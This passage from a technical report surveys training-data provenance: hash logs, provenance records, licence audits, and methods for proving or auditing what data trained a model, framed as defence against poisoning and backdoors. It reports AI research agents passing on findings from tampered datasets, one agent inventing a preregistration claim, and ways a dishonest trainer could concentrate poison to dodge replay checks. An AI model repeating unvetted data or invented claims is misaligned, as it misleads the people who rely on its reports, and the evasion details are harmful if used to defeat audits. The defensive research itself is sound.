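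Common Crawl is harder still to protect in this way. It has no moderators who could correct pages during a waiting period, so a spam comment on an abandoned blog may stay there until the crawler returns, however long that takes. Web pages also change so much for ordinary reasons that a change alone is weak evidence of tampering.

### Giving everyone the same list

A client who checks hashes still has to get them from somebody. An intruder in a maintainer's systems could change an address and its hash together, and the check would succeed. The intruder could also send the altered index to one company and the genuine one to everybody else, so other clients would have no reason to suspect anything.

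Carlini and colleagues suggest a *transparency log*, a public list that its operator can add to but cannot secretly rewrite. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose fraudulent website certificates. For a distributed dataset, each record would contain a picture's web address, caption and hash. The team did not build or test the dataset log.

Such logs usually arrange their records in a *hash tree*. Take a dataset with eight records, r₁ to r₈. The log first hashes each record to get h₁ to h₈. It then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair:

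h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄), h₅₆ = H(h₅ ‖ h₆), h₇₈ = H(h₇ ‖ h₈),

where ‖ means that one value follows directly after the other. Two more rounds produce a single hash R, the *root*:

h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄), h₅₋₈ = H(h₅₆ ‖ h₇₈), R = H(h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₈).

If anyone changes r₃, then h₃, h₃₄, h₁₋₄ and the root R all change, so R serves as a fingerprint of the whole dataset.

Suppose a client has r₃ and the published root and wants to know whether r₃ belongs to the dataset. The log needs to supply only h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₋₈. The client hashes r₃ to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂ to get h₁₋₄, and combines that with h₅₋₈ to get R. If R equals the published root, r₃ is in the dataset.

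A proof for one record among eight needs three hashes because 2³ = 8, and each doubling of the dataset adds one more. Five billion lies between 2³² (about 4.3 billion) and 2³³ (about 8.6 billion), so a proof for a dataset of that size needs about 33 hashes, or 1,056 bytes with SHA-256. A list of all five billion hashes would take up 160 gigabytes.

These short proofs are useful to someone who has only part of the data, such as a researcher with a small selection from LAION-5B or an auditor who wants to check a few hundred examples. A client who downloads the whole index can compute the root directly and doesn't need them. A basic proof of this kind can show that a record is present, but not that one is absent.

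The tree also lets clients check that the log has only grown. If the maintainer adds eight more records whose root is R′, the new root of the whole log is H(R ‖ R′). A client who kept the old root needs only R′ to confirm that the first eight records are unchanged and in the same order. For datasets of other sizes, the proof works the same way but takes a few more hashes.

None of this helps if the operator keeps two trees and shows different roots to different clients. To detect this, clients or independent observers have to compare the roots they receive. The comparison is easy because a root is only 32 bytes and anyone can post it in several public places.

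A permanent public log could also conflict with the need to remove records. When LAION cleaned its index, it removed tens of millions of harmless links along with the suspect ones, so that comparing the old and new versions wouldn't reveal which were suspect. A log that published every record in full would keep the suspect links available forever. Publishing only hashes of the records would reduce this problem, but clients would need to get the records from elsewhere.

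If people compare a log's roots, clients no longer have to trust the maintainer to give everyone the same list or to leave old records unchanged. They still have to trust the maintainer about the captions. A curator could use a log for snapshots in the same way. The table applies only if clients also check the hashes.

| Party | What clients could now detect | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
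| Website | A file that changed after the maintainer hashed it | The file was harmless when the maintainer hashed it |
| Maintainer | Different lists for different clients, or altered old records | The captions are accurate |
| Curator | Different snapshots for different clients | Moderators caught the malicious edits |
| Download tool | A special version for one client, if the tool has its own log | The published version does what it should |

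The table omits the client who trains the model because these checks protect the client, not the people who later use the model. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) explain in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that version-control tools such as DVC and lakeFS can tie a training run to one fixed state of a dataset, but that developers can't reproduce a trained model bit for bit. A hash of the finished model can confirm that a user has the file the developer released, but not which data the developer used to make it.

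## What should a provenance record contain, and do such records work?

A developer who checks a hash learns that a page hasn't changed since Common Crawl stored it, but not who wrote the page or what a pipeline did to it afterwards. That information belongs in a provenance record. In an invented example, a blog article compares two family cars, and an unknown visitor praises Citroën in a comment below it. If the page went through a pipeline like the one behind Dolma 3, a full record for the resulting document might look like this.

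| Entry | Contents | Who could vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Web address, author of the article, and a note that the comment came from a visitor without an account | The blog's owner |
| Collection | Date and time of the crawl, hash of the stored page | Common Crawl |
| Licence | The blog's terms of use, or "none stated" | The blog's owner, for the article only |
| Extraction | Program and version, and which parts of the page it kept | The developer |
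| Filtering | Scores from the language and quality filters, and the pass marks | The developer |
| Deduplication | The near-copies that the developer discarded in favour of this page | The developer |
| Rewriting | The model and the instructions it received, if any | The developer |
| Final text | Hash of the text used in training | The developer |

No party in the last column observed every step. Common Crawl can confirm that its crawler received the page from that address at that minute, but not who wrote the comment. It is better for each party to sign its own entries, because a developer's signature on the whole record would cover several things the developer knows only from others.

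Storage is a minor obstacle. At 500 bytes each, records for the 9.7 billion documents left after the Olmo team's deduplication would fill just under five terabytes, and a developer needs to record details such as program versions only once per dataset. Finding out who wrote a page is much harder, and for most web pages nobody will ever know.

### Using a record before and after training

The simplest use of a provenance record is to exclude a source before training. Nonsense from the Nepenthes tarpit got past FineWeb's language filter, but a developer who knows the tarpit's address can drop all of its pages without reading them.

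Sometimes a source is too large or too useful to drop. Removing the articles that two accounts mass-produced for the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia would leave very little of it. A developer could instead use the edit history to identify those articles and sample them less often than the rest.

Records also help people trace a fault after training. FineWeb's timestamps let Zhang and colleagues match the Nepenthes page to a particular Common Crawl capture. Nobody can work out which of Wikipedia's mistakes were in the original BERT's training data, because its developers left no record of the dump they used.

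Finding the source of a fault doesn't repair the model. According to Reese and colleagues, completely removing a known backdoor without harming the model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem. A developer who traces a backdoor to one website may therefore have to retrain the model without that website, which is extremely expensive for a large model. For this reason, provenance records are more valuable before training than after it.

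### Formats and signatures

Most published formats describe a whole dataset rather than each document in it. The oldest in common use is the *datasheet*, a set of written answers about why and how a dataset was made, what it contains, how it was processed, and who distributes and maintains it. People have to read datasheets one at a time. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that this becomes unmanageable when a model trains on hundreds of datasets. It introduces a tool that instead generates a "Data Provenance Card", a structured file that programs can search and developers can join to other cards when they combine datasets.

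Version 1.1 of Croissant, the format for describing datasets to programs, added a way to record provenance. According to MLCommons (2026), it can link a dataset, a file or a single record to its source data, the processing steps, and the people or software responsible. Common Crawl has adopted this version. MLCommons also reports that 700,000 datasets carry Croissant metadata, but that figure isn't limited to version 1.1, and the metadata for many of them may contain no processing history.

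The MLCommons Croissant specification requires a licence, a creator and a publication date, but only recommends a creation date for the dataset. It also allows a hosting site to generate the metadata from existing documentation, which saves work but can copy mistakes from a dataset's web page into the Croissant file.

Machine-learning bills of materials come from the software industry, where a bill of materials lists the components of a program. RAND's *Data Provenance*, a page of security advice, lists CycloneDX, one such format, among its ready-made options. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that CycloneDX and a similar format, SPDX, can describe the whole chain from a dataset through a model to an application. But people have to collect the information by hand, because no tool fills in either format automatically.

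| Format | What it describes | Main contents | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | Purpose, composition, collection, processing, uses, maintenance | The dataset's creators, usually without a signature |
| Croissant 1.1 | A dataset, file or record | Licence, creator, files, sources, processing steps | The people or software named in the metadata |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | A dataset passed between organisations | Source, place and method of origin, consent, permitted use | The organisation named as issuer |
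| Machine-learning bill of materials | A model and its components | Datasets, versions, licences, suppliers | The supplier, who can sign the file |
| C2PA content credentials | A single picture, video or other media file | How somebody made and edited the file | The holder of the certificate used to sign it |

Signatures are central only to C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program attaches a signed statement to a picture, along with a hash that ties the statement to that exact file. This suits image datasets in principle, because the record travels with each picture, but websites often strip it when they resize or recompress an upload. Most pictures on the web never had such a record, so a developer can't treat a missing one as a sign of tampering.

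### How often the records are wrong

Researchers have studied the accuracy of the licence entry far more closely than that of any other. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers that includes Mahari and colleagues, audited 1,858 datasets used to fine-tune language models. For each dataset, they gathered every licence shown on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three sites where people find datasets. They then looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself, not the accompanying code. If they found several, they classified the dataset by the strictest.

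The auditors report that the sites showed too permissive a licence for 29%, 27% and 16% of datasets respectively. These figures include datasets for which a site showed no licence and the auditors found a restrictive one. The paper's counts also allow a calculation limited to datasets for which a site did show a licence.

| Site | No licence shown | Licence shown | Auditors found stricter terms (share of licences shown) | Auditors found no licence for the data (share of licences shown) |
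|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 519 datasets | 11% | 22% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 569 datasets | 22% | 31% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 559 datasets | 2% | 8% |

Just over half of the licences shown on Hugging Face were too permissive or had no clear basis, compared with about a tenth on Papers with Code. The auditors think contributors often made an honest mistake, copying the licence for a project's code and assuming it covered the data too.

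Through careful work, the auditors greatly reduced the share of datasets without a licence, to 30%. They could not always tell whether the creators of these remaining datasets had left out the licence on purpose. They also relied on creators' statements about their own datasets, and a creator who copied text from elsewhere may have had no right to license it.

The group's next audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), therefore traced 3,916 datasets to their original sources and compared the datasets' licences with the sources' terms. Datasets that make up 79% of the text, 55% of the speech and 65% of the video had a permissive or missing licence even though at least one of their sources restricted commercial use. The restrictions on text often came from companies whose models had generated the examples, and those on speech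 and video often came from YouTube, the source of about 70% of that material.

No licence or statement of intended use existed for 19% of the text datasets, 14% of the speech datasets and 36% of the video datasets. The text figure was 30% the year before, but this audit covered twice as many text datasets, so the drop may not reflect better record-keeping.

Newer studies follow licences from datasets into models and applications. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96.5% of the datasets labelled with common permissive licences lacked the licence's full text, which those licences require people to pass on. *Don't Trust the Label* examines 232,270 chains, each made up of a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that uses the model. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. For example,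 the popular language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 carries a permissive licence, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have none.

Jewitt and colleagues call this "license laundering", which is a little harsh because courts haven't settled whether a model must inherit the licence of its training data. But their results show how quickly licence information disappears. The Wikipedia dataset in their sample carries two licences that require people to share adaptations on the same terms. It starts 4,849 chains, and only 86 of them keep both kinds of licence to the end. The overall rate of loss may be higher or lower, because the study could include only models whose developers declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face.

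Licence errors don't poison a model, but they are some evidence of how accurate provenance records are. A licence is a short public entry that anyone can look up, and people still get it wrong or lose it. Entries about how somebody collected or filtered the data are harder to check, so I see little reason to expect them to be more accurate.

### Judging data by its source

Even an accurate record helps only if a developer can tell which sources to distrust. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed an early way to do this automatically. They divided the training data into groups with a common origin, such as readings from the same sensor. For each group G in the dataset D, they trained one model on everything and another without that group, and removed the group if

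accuracy(D without G) > accuracy(D),

measured on data they trusted. They also designed a version for cases in which no trusted data exists. The method detected more poison than earlier ones that ignored origin, because a whole group of bad examples has a more visible effect than a single one.

The test transfers badly to web-scale language models. A developer would have to train an extra model for every group, and a crawl has millions of websites. The test also detects only poison that lowers accuracy, so it would have missed the backdoors in Hu and colleagues' largest models, which didn't lower it. An attacker who leaves one comment on each of several thousand sites would be even harder to catch, because no single site would have much effect.

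Graf and colleagues suggest three uses of provenance that don't require extra training runs, but they have not tested any of them. The one that looks most practical is to separate comments from the rest of the page during text extraction, then delete them or filter them more strictly. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments that the team found, so a program that recognised its usual layouts could handle a large share of them. Developers would lose some useful discussion, and forums would need different treatment because they consist almost entirely of discussion.

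They could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. If such pages entered the training data at a tenth of the normal rate, an attacker would need to post about ten times as many comments to get the same number into the data. Good articles on those pages would also become rarer in the data.

The last suggestion is to compare successive crawls of a page and treat newly added comments as higher risk. But every honest comment is new at some point, so the developer would still have to decide which ones to keep. The comparison also would not flag a comment that was already there when the crawler first visited.

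### Five checks on a suspicious dataset

The best measurement of a provenance check comes from AI agents that search for data while they work, which differs from training. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) made tampered copies of public datasets on five topics and uploaded them to data-sharing sites, each with a misleading description. For instance, the genuine data on traffic stops in Philadelphia ended in 2018, so they invented records up to 2024 that showed a false trend in how often police stopped Black drivers. They kept the copies private but made them appear public to the test agents.

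They then asked three agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, to research the topics, without mentioning any dataset. In 49.56% of 450 runs, the agent reported the false findings without any caveat. The agents noticed a problem in only 6% of runs.

A second experiment, also with 450 runs, compared a plain request with two defences. One told the agent to act as a rigorous and honest scientist. The other added a provenance audit, in which the agent had to

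- look for credible papers that used the dataset,
- examine signs of popularity such as stars and downloads,
- run simple statistics to find anomalies,
- compare the dataset with others on the same topic, and
- consider whether somebody had manipulated it.

| Share of runs | Plain request | Scientist instructions | Instructions and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the tampered dataset | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
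| False findings got through, with or without a caveat | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| Agent flagged a problem with the dataset | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

Every run with the audit that presented the false findings included a caveat or a warning, whereas 16.7% of runs with the scientist instructions alone presented them with neither. The audit also advised against genuine datasets in three cases, a false alarm rate of 2.0% by the paper's count.

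These effects are large, but they may come less from provenance than the audit's name suggests. The comparison with other datasets best predicted whether an agent rated a dataset as high-risk, followed by the search for statistical anomalies, and both checks examine the data's contents. The checks on papers and popularity, which are closer to checking origin, were weaker predictors. All five checks ran together, so the experiment can't show how well any of them would work alone.

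The attacker also did not try to beat the audit. Gyevnár and colleagues note that most of the sites they used count an owner's own downloads, so popularity is easy to fake. A careful attacker could also avoid obvious anomalies in the numbers. Examining each item is practical for an agent that has found a handful of datasets, but not for a developer with billions of web pages. For training data, the audit seems most useful when someone is deciding whether to accept a whole dataset from a supplier.

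Nobody appears to have run the corresponding experiment on pretraining, with one model trained on data selected by provenance and another on data selected without it, both exposed to the same poison. The case for provenance in pretraining therefore rests mainly on argument.

### What governments ask for

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance titled *AI Data Security*. They advise organisations to use reliable sources, protect data with hashes and digital signatures, and track where data came from and how it moved through their systems. They also recommend keeping this history in a signed database that people can add to but not rewrite. These recommendations are close to the record described at the start of this section, but they are voluntary.

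The laws are binding but require much less detail. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. The duty began in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. The official template requires them to list the main datasets and, for web data they collected themselves, the top 10% of domains by amount of content, with a lower requirement for small companies. That list would miss most comments scattered over thousands of minor blogs.

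California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a general description of their training datasets. The description must cover the sources or owners, the period of collection, any cleaning or processing, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal information. Neither law requires a record for each document. A developer could comply with both and still have trained on 250 poisoned documents. An outsider also can't tell from the published summary whether the model was trained on the data described.

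In *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, an opinion piece for the University of Southampton, Sackley complains that the United Kingdom has no standard for what counts as a trusted training dataset and no single body in charge of the problem.

### When the record itself is false

A provenance record can be complete and carry valid signatures but still be untrue, because anyone willing to poison a dataset would presumably also sign a statement that it is clean. False labels can spread widely even without a signature. The Books3 dataset contained 196,640 books from a pirate library but circulated under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Whoever applied that licence had no right to grant it, and people who relied on it had no protection when a Danish rights group forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023.

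False records can also do harm, and a more detailed record gives an attacker more places to put persuasive lies. In Gyevnár and colleagues' experiment, some of the misleading descriptions criticised the genuine dataset, and agents sometimes repeated the criticism and preferred the tampered copy. One agent reported that the tampered study had been registered in advance, which the description had never claimed.

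Still, a signature can be useful even when the signed statement is false, because it shows who made the statement. If someone discovers that a supplier signed a false entry, developers can check everything else that supplier signed. A company with customers and contracts has a lot to lose from such a discovery. A supplier of data like that in *Phantom Transfer* would have to either disclose the hidden instruction or sign a false entry.

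Provenance records work better if each entry makes a narrow claim. For example, Common Crawl can know that it fetched a page at 14:05, and others may be able to check this. No supplier of web data can honestly claim that a dataset contains nothing malicious.

The reply is much weaker for the open web, where people don't sign their comments. If developers required signatures, an attacker could invent new identities about as easily as new comments, and the rule would shut out most honest bloggers. For such material, the most useful entry may be a truthful "unknown". In the example of the two family cars, nobody can say who praised Citroën or why, but a developer who knows that the comment came from a visitor without an account can leave it out.

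## Can a developer prove which data a model was trained on?

Publishing a dataset with a hash for every document, a signed provenance record, and the finished model does not prove that the model was trained on exactly that dataset. The developer may have skipped part of the data, trained on other data as well, or altered the weights afterwards. An employee or intruder could have done the same without the developer's knowledge.

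The obvious check is to repeat the training and compare the results, but this takes as much computation as the original run. Even a faithful repeat ends with slightly different weights because of tiny differences in how the hardware calculates. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence that requires less computation.

### What a model remembers during training

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the *proof of training data*, a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular model. The developer hands over a training transcript, which contains the data in training order, the code and settings, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training). The verifier must determine whether the transcript is genuine.

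The main test relies on the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the team measures memorisation as

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on d),

where the loss is higher when the model predicts a text badly. If the developer trained on d just before saving a checkpoint, M should jump at that checkpoint. The verifier looks for such jumps in a random 1% of the documents, and they are missing if the developer made the checkpoint up.

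A cleverer cheat might search for an innocent-looking dataset that would lead to the same final weights. Earlier research showed that crafted or reordered examples can push a model in a chosen direction. Choi and colleagues block this by deriving both the starting weights and the order of the documents from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one character in one document changes both, so a cheat can't design an example for a particular moment in training.

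If part of the training still looks suspicious, the verifier can repeat only that part. The team tested these methods on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and 18 checkpoints. Excluding any retraining, the new tests took 1.3% as much computation as training. They detected transcripts spliced together from two runs and could tell when the developer had skipped 5% of the data in a segment.

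Additions are harder to catch, because a verifier can't test whether a model remembers documents that nobody has disclosed. When Choi and colleagues added undeclared computer code amounting to 5% of one segment, the weights moved suspiciously far and retraining confirmed the discrepancy. But a segment contained about 490 million tokens, so they had added roughly 25 million. Souly and colleagues planted a gibberish backdoor with 250 documents containing about 420,000 tokens, one sixtieth as many. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect small additions or the backdoors they might plant.

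### Replaying one step in a hundred

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, check individual training steps instead of long segments. A step is one update of the weights after the model has processed one batch of data. Their program runs alongside the training and does the following at every step:

1. It records short fingerprints of the weights, of the optimiser's state (the running averages that the training algorithm keeps) and of the batch.
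2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and the new state.
3. It derives a random number from these entries. In one case out of a hundred, the number tells it to restore the earlier state, repeat the update with the declared code and compare the results.
4. It signs the entries and links them by hash to those of the previous step, so nobody can remove or insert a step later.

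The trainer commits to the results of the training steps before learning which ones the program will replay. The program also limits the size of the declared code, since someone could otherwise hide training data inside it.

Hashing every weight at every step would take too long, so the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix with fewer columns and hashes the product. If the fixed matrix has l columns, an edit to a row of weights can leave the product unchanged only if it alters at least l + 1 numbers in that row, so a cheat can't hide an edit to just a few weights.

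Liu and Sharma inserted undeclared text, removed declared text and substituted one for the other, spreading each change evenly over the training run. They describe detection as near-certain for every amount that earlier studies found effective for poisoning, but give no single rate. The 2023 memorisation test, which they ran for comparison, did not reliably catch insertions. With 1% of steps replayed, training a 2-billion-parameter model took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

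The even spread matters a great deal. If someone tampers with k steps and every replay of a tampered step exposes the change, the chance that nobody notices is

0.99^k.

The chance of escaping detection is 8% if 250 documents are spread over 250 steps, 90% if they are put into ten steps, and 99% if they are all in one. They could fit into one step, because the GPT-2 run described above processed 491,520 tokens per step. A backdoor learned in so few steps might not last, but a dishonest trainer could choose steps near the end of the run. Replaying 10% of steps would lower the chance of escaping with ten tampered steps to 35%, but would take more computation. The paper's formal guarantee is also based on the number of tampered steps, not documents, and it is much weaker against someone who designs a change to the weights to leave the fingerprint intact.

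The method also depends on a program that runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume that the trainer can't forge its output. As a test, they gave an AI agent, Kimi K3, eight hours to produce a false record that would pass, and it failed. They did not commission a full professional security audit. One failed attempt is weak evidence that the program can resist attack by a company, which might have strong commercial reasons to break it.

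### Proving every step

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that somebody carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. Applied to training, it removes the gaps between replayed steps and the need to trust a program on the developer's computer, while letting the developer keep the data secret.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, describe such a system for LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a model's original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, so that the model uses W + BA. Before training, the developer publishes three hashes, which cover

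- the dataset, with each example's source, licence and preprocessing,
- the starting weights, and
- a manifest of the training settings and any limits on the data, such as a cap on medical examples.

For each training step, the developer then proves that the batch came from the committed dataset and that the update followed the manifest. Each proof starts from the weights the previous one ended with, so the developer cannot insert an undeclared step between them. Finally, the system combines all the proofs into a single proof of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop can check in under 200 milliseconds.

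Proving one training step took 16.8 seconds with smaller LoRA matrices and 31.2 seconds with larger ones. At that rate, proving the 10,000 steps that the paper counts as one pass through the data would take two to four days. The model's perplexity also rose by 2% to 3%, because the proofs work with whole numbers and the system has to approximate some calculations. For the same reason, the system accepts small rounding errors, which a dishonest trainer might be able to exploit.

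These costs are hard to interpret without knowing how large the model was. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey of proof costs, lists its size as not reported. The survey gives clearer figures for another system, VeriLoRA, which takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving ten thousand steps would take one data-centre GPU two weeks to a month. That may be acceptable for a hospital's or bank's model, particularly if the developer can fine-tune in fewer steps.

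Proving pretraining is much less practical, because pretraining updates every weight and takes far more steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a proving time of about 15 minutes per step for an earlier system, Kaizen, on the image classifier VGG-11. If each of the 18,000 steps in the small GPT-2 run took as long, the proof would take about six months. Liu and Sharma mention a 2026 design for proving the training of the most advanced models, but it is a formal sketch and needs dedicated hardware.

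### Inferring the data from a model's answers

All of these methods need the developer's cooperation, but a company that suspects someone of fine-tuning a model on its data without permission can usually only ask the model questions. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit designed for this situation.

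The auditor begins with blank questions, or with openings such as "however", and collects what the model writes. A program turns each answer into a vector, shifts it slightly and converts it back into a new question. This avoids a trap, since a model asked about a company's medical records would produce similar-sounding medical text even if it had never seen them. After gathering 2,000 answers, the auditor compares them with 2,000 of the company's own documents. The similarity score is

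S = m / e^(kγ),

where m measures similarity in meaning, γ measures the difference in characteristic vocabulary, and k sets how much vocabulary counts. The auditor concludes that the model used the data only if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for S is above 0.5.

Huang and colleagues tried this on medical conversations, medical encyclopedia articles and Delaware court decisions, using models with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters. For each dataset, they chose a decoy on the same subject, such as court decisions from Arizona. On average, the audit identified 95.62% of the true sources and wrongly flagged 4.38% of the decoys. These averages are over a range of thresholds that worked well on the same three datasets, so the error rates could be higher on new ones. In the closest cases, the interval for a true source was 0.513 to 0.602 and the interval for a decoy was 0.462 to 0.526, so the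 two overlapped slightly.

The audit worked well against three attempts to hide the source. In one, the auditor had different documents from those used in training, though from the same collection. In another, the trainer paraphrased everything first. In the third, the trainer fine-tuned a "teacher" model on the company's data and then used the decoy dataset to pass what the teacher had learned to the released model. The company's data still scored between 0.61 and 0.81.

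The last test also shows that a dataset with a low score may still have been used in training. The decoy played a direct part in training the released model, but it scored only 0.42 to 0.46. The audit can therefore support a claim that a developer used certain data, but not that the developer used nothing else.

Huang and colleagues warn that the evidence also weakens when a small amount of a company's data is mixed into a lot of other text. The smallest share they tested was a quarter of the mixture.

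### Which methods could catch 250 documents?

| Method | What the verifier needs to see | What the verifier has to trust | Smallest undeclared addition caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation and retraining (Choi and colleagues) | All the data, the code and the checkpoints | That nobody has found a way around the tests | About 25 million tokens in one segment, the smallest amount tested |
| Replaying 1% of steps (Liu and Sharma) | The signed record, the starting weights and the final weights | The recording program on the trainer's computer | Usually a few hundred documents in separate steps, but rarely the same documents in one step |
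| Zero-knowledge proof (Akgül and colleagues) | The published hashes and the final proof | The proof system and the starting model | In principle, a single example |
| Statistical audit (Huang and colleagues) | The model's answers and a sample of the suspected source | That the threshold suits the new data | A quarter of the fine-tuning data, the smallest share tested |

Only the zero-knowledge proof is precise enough to catch 250 hidden documents wherever the trainer puts them. But it covers fine-tuning, not pretraining, and Souly and colleagues' main experiment put the 250 documents in the pretraining data. A developer can start from a model that already has a backdoor, prove every fine-tuning step honestly, and still release a model with a backdoor. For pretraining, replaying a sample of steps is the closest to practical, though Liu and Sharma have not tested it on models larger than 2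 billion parameters.

### A valid proof of poisoned data

These methods are designed to expose a trainer who hides something, but an honest trainer can still use poisoned data. If someone posts poisoned comments on public websites and the curation pipeline doesn't remove them, they become part of the declared dataset, with correct hashes. Every step then replays correctly, and the final proof is a valid proof that the model was trained on a dataset containing those comments. A false licence label would pass in the same way.

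Liang and colleagues instead let a developer prove how well the finished model scores on texts chosen by an auditor. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit the test. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and this time doesn't depend on how long the model was trained. An auditor who knows a backdoor's trigger could use this method to test for the backdoor, but one who doesn't would probably choose texts on which the model behaves normally.

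Proofs of training data are more useful once somebody has discovered a poisoned page. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to a dataset and a model, proves that the model was trained on the dataset, and later answers auditors' questions about them without revealing either. Liu and Sharma's record contains a hash for every short run of tokens in the training data, so anyone with a copy of the page can check whether the model trained on it. The tokens have to match exactly, so the check would miss a paraphrased copy. But if developers kept such records, outsiders could find out which models had trained on the tarpit pages that Zhang and colleagues found in Common Crawl, even where the training data is secret.

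## Does learning from several sources give protection that one source cannot?

A developer who can prove which data went into a model may still have trained it on poisoned data. Some researchers therefore assume that part of the data is bad and study how much harm it can do. That depends on whether the developer has one pool of examples or several sources that an attacker must corrupt separately.

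### A limit that more data cannot remove

Suppose a quarter of all honest examples in a dataset of road signs show the same picture, and the developer doesn't know whether its correct label is "stop" or "yield". An attacker controls 20% of the dataset and uses all of it to show that picture with the wrong label. The honest examples make up the other 80%, so the picture appears with its correct label in 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% of the dataset. Both labels are equally common for the picture, and collecting more data would only confirm the tie. A model that learns the wrong label will fail on a quarter of future inputs.

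Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no learning algorithm can escape this problem, even with unlimited data and computing power. If an attacker controls a share α of the examples in one pool, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below

α/(1 − α),

which is 0.25 for α = 0.2. To get 90% accuracy, a developer needs a pool with less than about 9% corrupted examples.

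This worst case requires a task in which one ambiguous input is very common. The floor also applies only if the model always gives the same answer to the same input. A model that tossed a coin on the ambiguous sign would be wrong about it only half the time, for an error rate of 0.125. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) gives an algorithm that gets as close as desired to half the old floor on any task, and earlier work had shown that no algorithm can do better. Blanc also shows that without very common inputs, a model can do about as well without tossing coins. But even the lower floor doesn't fall as the pool grows.

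### Five sources instead of one pool

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) studies a developer who has N separate sources with m examples each. The attacker can see all the data, knows the learning algorithm, and can completely rewrite some of the sources, but fewer than half. The honest sources all draw their examples from the same distribution.

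Their algorithm has three steps:

1. For each pair of sources, find the candidate model whose error rate differs most between the two. That difference is the distance between the sources.
2. Trust a source if it is within a set distance of at least half of the others.
3. Merge the trusted sources and choose the model that makes the fewest errors on them.

Let s(n) be the largest gap that chance is likely to leave between a model's error rate on n honest examples and its true error rate. Every honest source gives error rates within s(m) of the truth, so any two honest sources are within 2·s(m) of each other. Because honest sources are in the majority, they all pass. A corrupted source can pass only if it is within 2·s(m) of at least one honest source, which puts it within 3·s(m) of the truth. An attacker's data can therefore stay in the training set only if it deviates by about as little as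 chance would, and this limit shrinks as the sources get larger.

If k sources are honest and α is the share of corrupted ones, then with high probability

excess error ≤ 2·s(km) + 6α·s(m).

Excess error is how much worse the chosen model is than the best candidate. The first term is the usual error from having limited data, here the km honest examples. The second is the harm the attacker can still do, which is proportional to the share of corrupted sources and falls as each source gets larger.

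The table shows what the bound gives if s(n) = 1/√n, ignoring constants and logarithms inside s.

| Sources | Corrupted | Examples per source | Limited data | Attacker | Bound on excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.0012 | 0.0022 |
| 10 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0067 | 0.006 | 0.0127 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.012 | 0.0123 |

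With five sources of 10,000 examples and one of them corrupted, the bound is 0.022, compared with a floor of 0.25 for a single pool with a fifth of its examples corrupted. The table overstates this gap for more flexible models, because their s(n) is closer to √(d/n), where d measures how many different patterns the model can fit. With d = 100, the bound for the same five sources rises to 0.22, and for a large neural network it would be useless at any realistic source size. Even so, larger sources push this bound towards zero but don't lower the floor for a single pool.

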